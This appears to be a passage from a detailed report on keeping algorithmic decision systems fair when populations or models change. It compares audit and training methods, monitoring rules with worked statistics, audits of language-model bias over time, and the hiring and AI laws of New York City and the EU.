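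The audit covers fewer kinds of change than its name suggests, because only the features of people with the same group and outcome can differ from the test data. Ehyaei and colleagues treat the recorded groups and outcomes as correct and don't allow anyone's group or outcome to change. They prove that every population they consider therefore has the same group shares and base rates as the test data. A model could pass this audit for demographic parity and still fail if one group's base rate changed. Somebody also has to choose how far the population can be from the test data, and few employers or city officials could say whether next year's applicants will be within 0.1 or 0.5 of this year's.

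A broader definition of distance can allow group shares to change, but Taturyan and colleagues show that the results may then be useless. They consider the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To let a group's share change from 50% to anywhere between 10% and 90%, the auditor has to allow a divergence of 0.37. The same allowance would let the share of people who are wrongly flagged rise from 10% to about 43% in both groups, even if the group shares didn't change. An audit this broad would fail almost any useful model, for reasons unrelated to the change the auditor was worried about.

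#### Training for stability

Taturyan and colleagues avoid this by considering only changes in group shares. Their method builds on the earlier result that a model meets demographic parity if its overall selection rate doesn't depend on the mix of groups. It starts by picking 30 possible values for one group's share, usually spread over most of the range from 0 to 100%. For each, it reweights the data and trains a simple model. It then calculates the selection rate of every model at 60 other values of the group's share, and looks for the most accurate weighted average of the models that satisfies

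average of (overall selection rate − t)² ≤ δ

Here t is a target selection rate, by default the rate of an ordinary model, and δ is the allowed deviation. The left side is the squared gap between the groups multiplied by the variance of the group's share, plus the squared difference between the average selection rate and the target. Keeping this sum small therefore limits the gap and keeps the average rate near the target. The method adds two trivial models, one that selects everyone and one that selects nobody, so that some combination always meets the condition.

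The table shows the results for demographic parity when Taturyan and colleagues trained models on Californian data and tested them in the 11 other states. They set every method except ordinary training to allow a gap of 1 percentage point.

| Method | Accuracy | Average gap between White and other residents (points) | Largest difference from target selection rate in any state (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
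| Ordinary training | 75.1% | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| Training for stability | 76.4% | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Fairness constraint during training | 76.0% | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Adjustment after training | 75.3% | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 | 40.3 |

Training for stability kept the overall selection rate closest to the target and was slightly more accurate than the other methods, but its gap was five times the limit. Only Shifty met the limit. A model can do this by selecting almost nobody, and Shifty's selection rate was so far from the target that it must have given most people the same prediction.

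This method's guarantee covers the overall selection rate when group shares change, which is useful to an agency that has to plan for a certain number of investigations. It adds less protection against unfairness, because changes in group shares alone can't widen a fixed model's gap. The gaps in the new states came from other differences between their populations and California's, which the method doesn't cover.

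The method takes little computing time. Training took about four minutes on the Californian data, about twice as long as training with an ordinary fairness constraint. On the old census dataset, the method lost more accuracy than the other methods when Taturyan and colleagues required a small gap in selection rates, but on COMPAS it did better than two of them.

### No outcomes for the new population

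After a population changes, an organisation often has data about the new people before it knows their outcomes, such as whether they were suitable, ill or in debt. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proposes a way to adjust a model using the new people's features and groups but not their outcomes. The method assumes that only base rates and group shares have changed.

It starts by estimating the new base rate in each group. In one version, this uses the known error rates of the model:

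base rate = (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the hiring model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and it now selects 17% of group B, the group's new base rate is (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 10%.

The method then corrects each person's predicted probability. In group B, the odds of being suitable have fallen from 1:4 to 1:9, so the method multiplies the odds of everyone in that group by 4/9, which lowers a predicted probability of 50% to 31%. Finally, it sets a separate cut-off for each group so that both have the same selection rate, choosing the rate with the lowest estimated error.

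In one experiment with artificial data, the base rates in two groups changed from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates (points) | Equalized odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 82.7% | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Equal selection rates, uncorrected probabilities | 81.0% | 2.3 | 14.9 |
| Label-free correction | 81.0% | 2.0 | 15.2 |
| Cut-offs chosen with the true outcomes | 81.8% | 3.7 | 10.4 |

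The correction nearly removed the gap in selection rates and lowered accuracy by less than two points. But it made the equalized odds gap about five times as large, so it suits only an organisation that has decided to prioritise demographic parity. It also did little better than the simpler method that used the uncorrected probabilities. This is to be expected, because the correction doesn't change the order of applicants within a group. If an employer selects the top 30% of each group, it picks the same people with or without the correction. The correction helps only to estimate how accurate the model is and choose how many people to select.

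The method needs about 500 new cases per group to bring the gap below 5 points. It reduced the gap on the old census dataset from 18.9 points to 1.3, but accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. However, the experimenters created the shift by resampling the data, which ensured that the method's main assumption was true.

The method assumes that people with the same group and outcome have the same features as before, which data without outcomes can't confirm. Suppose again that the model's selection rate in group B has dropped from 24% to 17%. The base rate may have fallen to 10%. Or it may still be 20%, but suitable applicants now have less conventional careers and the model selects only 45% of them, which also gives a selection rate of 17% (0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.10). In the first case, the model misclassifies 11% of group B and still meets equalized odds. In the second, it misclassifies 19% and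 rejects most of the suitable applicants. The method would give the first explanation in both cases.

Examining the features more closely can sometimes disprove the assumption, for instance if many new applicants are unlike anyone in the old data. But the same features are always compatible with more than one set of outcomes, so only outcomes from the new population can settle the question. A few may be enough when the change is large. If the true positive rate has fallen from 80% to 45%, a sample containing about 16 suitable applicants would probably reveal it. If 20% of applicants are suitable, finding 16 takes a random sample of about 80, including some whom the model would reject.

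Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, use a small sample of new outcomes to retrain the model. They measure the correlation between group and outcome. For two equally large groups, this correlation is 0.20 if the base rates are 30% and 50%, and zero if the base rates are equal. The higher the correlation, the more accuracy a model loses by meeting demographic parity. If the correlation later falls, a model trained on the old data still loses more accuracy than parity requires in the new population, and it may also have become less fair.

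The sample needs only each person's group and outcome. From it, Roh and colleagues estimate a range for the new correlation, then resample the old training data to match. A team can then apply any standard method of fair training. In experiments on artificial and real data, this resampling improved both the accuracy and the fairness of three existing methods, and it still helped when the estimated correlation was wrong. But it changes only how many people in the training data have each combination of group and outcome. If suitable applicants in group B now have different careers, the resampled data will still describe the careers of past applicants.

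### Which population changes each method covers

The table compares the methods on the four kinds of change described earlier.

| Method | Group shares | Base rates | Mix inside a group | Fixed places, higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted tests | covered | covered | covered for recorded subgroups | covered if the team repeats the selection |
| Shifty | covered within the stated range | missed | covered for the subgroups specified | missed |
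| Wasserstein audit | missed, but harmless at a fixed cut-off | missed | covered up to the chosen distance | missed |
| Training for stability | covered, including the overall selection rate | missed for demographic parity | missed | missed |
| Label-free correction | covered | covered | selection rates stay equal, but accuracy estimates may be wrong | selection rates can stay equal for any number of places |
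| Resampling by Roh and colleagues | covered | covered | missed | missed |

The label-free correction can keep selection rates equal after any of these changes because it measures those rates in the new population. The organisation must know each applicant's group, and many don't. The model may also choose the wrong people within each group even when selection rates are equal.

Barrainkua and colleagues caution that handling fairness and population change separately can give worse results than a method designed for both, so combining separate methods may not be the best response to a population that changes in several ways at once. One example is the Boston intensive care model, which became less fair in the cardiac units after an adjustment for equalized odds.

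## Trial runs, monitoring and what the law requires

An organisation can learn the outcomes for a new population only by tracking what happens to the people in it. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests AI agents on fictional applicants, borrowers and patients, so it can't supply these outcomes. It serves as a screen before launch, whereas a compliance audit calculates impact ratios from an organisation's real applicants.

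An organisation can observe a model on the people it is meant for in three ways. In a silent run, the model scores real applicants but nobody uses the scores. In a live pilot, the organisation uses the scores for a limited time or for a limited number of people. Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use.

| | Silent run | Live pilot | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | scores and selection rates among real applicants | also how staff use the scores, and what the decisions lead to | also how all of these change over time |
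| Cost to the people judged | extra use of their data | the model's mistakes, for a limited number of people | the model's mistakes, for everyone until somebody notices |
| Outcomes that stay unseen | those of people the existing process didn't follow up | those of people the model rejected or didn't flag | those of people the model rejected or didn't flag |

During a silent run, the organisation learns immediately who is applying and how many people in each group would pass the cut-off. If the number of places is fixed, it also learns where the cut-off would fall at the current level of demand. This is enough to check demographic parity on the real population. The model hasn't affected anyone's treatment, so it can't have changed the outcomes. But a silent run doesn't show how staff will react to a score. A caseworker who sees that the model has flagged an application may look harder for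 a problem.

A live pilot does show this, but it subjects some people to needless investigations. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of welfare applicants in one group and 10% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, a city needs about 430 applicants from each group. By then it will have needlessly investigated about 65 people. Experts can instead review the flagged files during a silent run, as Amsterdam's did before its pilot. Nobody then faces a home visit, but the review may miss things that a full investigation would find.

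In a pilot, the city can also assign applications at random, half to the model and half to caseworkers. Both groups of applications then come from a similar mix of people in the same weeks. Without random assignment, a difference between the model's results and last year's could come from a change in who applied.

### The people nobody follows up

In most pilots and most monitoring, the organisation learns outcomes only for the people it flagged or selected. Here are invented results for 1,000 welfare applicants from each of two groups.

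| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged, with a real problem | 50 | 50 |
| Not flagged, with a real problem | 20 | 150 |
| True positive rate | 71% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 5.4% | 6.3% |

If the city investigates only the people the model flags, it sees only the first two rows, where the groups are identical. The model meets predictive parity and has equal false positive shares, but the city can't tell that the model misses three quarters of the problems in group B.

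To find out, the city could check a random 100 of the 900 unflagged applicants in each group. It would expect to find about two problems in group A and 17 in group B. Allowing for sampling error, it could then estimate the true positive rate at between 44% and 91% in group A and between 18% and 34% in group B. These estimates are rough, but the ranges don't overlap. About 180 of the 200 checks would be on people whose applications were in order.

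An employer doesn't know how the people it rejects would have done in the job. It can't hire them at random, but it can interview a random sample of them, using interviewers who don't know the model's scores. This requires a list of the people the model left out. At Barcelona's employment agency, Galdón-Clavell found no record of the candidates that each platform search had excluded, so nobody could have drawn such a sample.

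### A monitoring rule

A promise to "monitor for bias" leaves as much unspecified as the fairness criterion it is supposed to protect. A more useful rule for the employer's hiring model might look like this.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | each job at each site, with a company-wide figure only as a supplement |
| Groups | sex, race, combinations of the two, and any subgroup the employer has reason to worry about |
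| Recorded every month | applicants, people with no recorded group, selection rates, scores, the cut-off and the number of places |
| Recorded as outcomes arrive | who passes probation, and the results of interviews with a random sample of rejected applicants |
| Alarm | impact ratio below 0.8 over the past 12 months, or below 0.75 over the past three |
| Immediate re-test | new site, recruitment campaign, model version or cut-off, or a shift of 10 percentage points in any group's share |
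| Consequence | a named manager decides within two weeks whether to suspend the model |

The unit matters because pooled results can pass while results for individual jobs fail, as Bommasani and colleagues found with pymetrics. A change in group shares can't by itself open a gap at a fixed cut-off, but the rule includes shares because if a group's share jumps, its new members probably differ from the old ones.

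The alarm needs to cover two periods, one month and 12 months, because monthly data alone would trigger too many false alarms. The model from the first example has a true impact ratio of 0.88, but with 100 applicants a month from each group, its measured ratio would fall below 0.8 in about one month out of four. An employer that checked each month separately would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the employer pooled 12 months of data, the chance of the measured ratio falling below 0.8 would be about one in 70.

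But a 12-month figure reacts slowly. If group B's selection rate suddenly fell far enough to lower the true ratio to 0.70, the figure would take about six months to drop below 0.8. The second alarm, which goes off when the three-month ratio falls below 0.75, would have about a three in four chance of catching this drop in the first full quarter. It would go off falsely about once in 30 quarters.

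Outcomes take longer to measure. Suppose an employer counts a hire as suitable after a six-month probation, and hiring takes two months. If the applicant population changes in January, the employer can't measure the model's errors on the new applicants until September, and by then it will have used the model on eight months of applicants. Interviewers' ratings arrive within weeks, but they are a proxy label with their own biases. Selection rates give an earlier warning, but they can't show why they have changed.

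### How long an audit result lasts

A model can also change while the people stay the same, which is a risk for organisations that rent a language model from a provider instead of running their own. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five providers whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. Each comparison kept the business pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total.

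Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. It received identical prompts both times. It gave founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money in 2025 and 0.37 more in 2026. In 2025 it also favoured French names over white American ones by 0.30 standard deviations, but by 2026 this preference had disappeared. The nine effects Facchini measured had changed significantly when tested together (p = 0.005). None had changed significantly on its own under the study's stricter test, which treats each founder name as one observation and corrects for multiple comparisons. Five weeks later, the model's results showed no detectable further change.

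The founders were fictional and identical in both years, so the population did not change. In the notation used earlier, P(A), P(Y | A) and P(X | Y, A) all stayed the same, but the rule that turns features into decisions changed. The result therefore doesn't measure how quickly an audit of a fixed model goes out of date as its applicants change. It also covers one model over one year. The 2025 data don't record which version of the model produced the responses, so Facchini can't say what the provider changed.

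Replacing a model can change where a gap appears. Between DeepSeek's 2025 model and its successor, the gap between the shares of elite and other founders who were funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount received fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. An auditor who checked only the amount would have recorded an improvement.

The customer may not know that the model has changed. In October 2026 Google began answering requests for gemini-3.7-flash with the next version, and mentioned this in its public change log. Providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every reply and repeating the audit whenever a provider announces a change.

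A fixed set of test cases can help distinguish the two kinds of change. Suppose an employer runs the same fictional applications through its model every month. If the impact ratio among real applicants falls but the results for the fictional ones stay the same, the likely cause is a change in the applicants or the cut-off. If the fictional applications' results change too, the model has changed. The employer needs to run each fictional application several times, because language models' results vary somewhat from run to run.

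### Models that had never seen the people they score

Few systems deployed outside the richer countries have had a published audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than 20 published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, and only 10 to 15 by their strictest definition. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector. The review comes from Eticas, which carries out such audits, and relies largely on Eticas's own work.

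The review's clearest example is a child-welfare model in an unnamed Latin American country. The model scores 3.9 million children, and local offices receive monthly lists of those with the highest predicted risk. Its developers excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents, from both the training and the test data, but the model still scores them. In the test data, it detected 73% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families, but no such figure exists for the excluded children.

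Monitoring could show whether the model's error rates differ between subgroups of the excluded children, but slowly. About three in 1,000 children in the data went through a separation. If the excluded children had a similar rate, 10,000 of them would include only about 30 cases, too few to compare error rates. Checking whether the model gives the excluded children unusually high or low scores would be much quicker.

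The same audit found that many migrant children lack a national identification number and are probably under-represented in the data. The model predicted high risk for citizens 1.62 times as often as for foreign children. This could mean that foreign children are safer, or that the authorities have fewer records of what happens to them. Eticas delivered the audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it, so outsiders can't check these findings.

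According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, three academic audits in India found that commercial face and speech recognition services that performed well on Western test sets did much worse on Indian faces and voices. An audit can also cover too few sites. Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating, operated in 40 centres, but the statistical part of its audit used 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39 there, its warnings were right for 68% of men and 39% of women. Each hospital's medical team negotiates its own alert thresholds, so the gap could be quite different elsewhere.

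### What the law requires

#### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains that an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. The law doesn't require any particular action if the results are poor, according to DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

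The audit would catch a failure caused by a changed population only in favourable conditions. A change just after one audit can go unnoticed until the next. An employer using a tool for the first time may rely entirely on other employers' data. After that, it may still use pooled data if it contributes its own. The employers in the pool need not be hiring for similar jobs, and the law sets no period the data must cover.

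Suppose one employer provides 5% of the applicants in a pool, and its impact ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.60 because its applicants have changed. If the highest group's selection rate stays the same everywhere and the other employers' ratios stay at 0.90, the pooled ratio falls only to 0.885.

For tools that give scores, the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, whatever cut-off the employer actually uses. In the earlier example with bell-shaped scores, the impact ratio was 0.89 at the 50th percentile and 0.77 at the 90th. The required audit would report 0.89 even if the employer interviewed only the top tenth. It would miss a gap that opened because more people were competing for the same number of jobs.

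A recent audit may not use data on recent applicants. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports, containing 116 audits, that appeared between July 2023 and November 2024. They found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the follow-ups seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. About one report in six used test data instead of records of the tool in use, and in at least one case the scores were random numbers. Some employers or auditors also replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which makes changes over time harder to trace.

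*Null Compliance* found published audit reports from only 5% of covered employers, according to Galdón-Clavell. But Gerchick and colleagues point out that employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, and the Comptroller's staff found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised improvements. Better enforcement would produce more audits without changing the population they cover.

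#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. It classes many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits as high-risk. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test such a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and statistically suitable for the people on whom the provider intends it to be used. The data must also reflect the geographical and social setting of that use, as far as the system's purpose requires. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to monitor it and to ensure that any input data the organisation controls are sufficiently representative.

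A provider that followed Article 10 should notice a mismatch that exists before launch, such as a model trained in one country and sold in another. Monitoring under Articles 26 and 72 could reveal a change that comes later. But those articles don't specify a fairness measure, which groups to compare, how often to check or what result should raise an alarm. A provider could track overall accuracy every quarter and miss a growing gap between groups, as several of the experiments on real data suggest. Facchini adds that the Act seems to set no notice period for changes to a general-purpose model that someone else has built a high-risk system on.

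None of these duties applies yet to hiring or welfare systems. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to Galdón-Clavell, the simplification package agreed in May 2026 postponed the date to 2 December 2027.

#### Disparate impact in the United States

In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern unequal effects and don't require proof of intent. The Justice Department and the EEOC have since moved against the hiring guidelines, but Title VII remains in force, so workers can still bring their own cases.

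New York State has amended its human rights law to include a similar test of business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

Disparate-impact law could catch a failure caused by a changed population, because it applies to outcomes for real applicants. But a case can begin only after the harm has occurred and somebody has found the disparity. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* explains that a rejected applicant would often need hiring data on many other candidates to prove a case. With federal agencies less active, fewer organizations have both the power and a reason to demand those data.

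### Cost, privacy and sensitive data

Careful monitoring costs money. Brookings notes that thorough fairness work takes skilled staff away from building new features, and that representative data are expensive to collect. Auditors also need companies to keep old versions of their models and the data those models used. But an employer can calculate selection rates by group mostly from records it already has, while random checks and interviews with rejected applicants take more work. A small employer could track selection rates continuously and do the other checks only after an alarm.

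Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that cost is not the real obstacle, because small teams on modest budgets carried out all the evaluations they describe. They have an interest in saying so. Most of the systems they covered also received light assessments, not full audits. An audit can also cost little because it checks very little. According to Brookings, an audit commissioned by the vendor HireVue examined the documents for one of the company's assessments but didn't test any data.

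Privacy is a harder objection to a silent run, because it uses people's data for a model that isn't helping to decide their cases. Amsterdam's Participation Council thought the city's data processing was disproportionate even for a working system. An organisation can limit the intrusion by calculating in advance how many people it needs, stopping at that number, and deleting the individual scores once it has the totals. These steps won't satisfy someone who objects to the scoring itself.

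Monitoring by group also requires records of race, disability or nationality, which organisations could leak or misuse. But the child-welfare model gave children from indigenous communities higher predicted risks even though its designers had excluded indigenous status. The auditors recommended recording the status for evaluation only. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, similarly allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that they restrict access and delete the data afterwards.

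New York City doesn't let auditors infer an applicant's race or sex, which avoids wrong guesses but leaves many people out. In the study by Gerchick and colleagues, 83% of audits lacked race or sex for some applicants. For each impact ratio, the researchers considered the extreme case in which all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them. In that case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure was 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

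A confidential survey, stored apart from the hiring files, would let more people answer without fear that a recruiter will see their reply. The employer could then contact a random sample of those who didn't answer to find out whether they differ from those who did. Some will refuse again, and people who expect discrimination may be the most likely to refuse.
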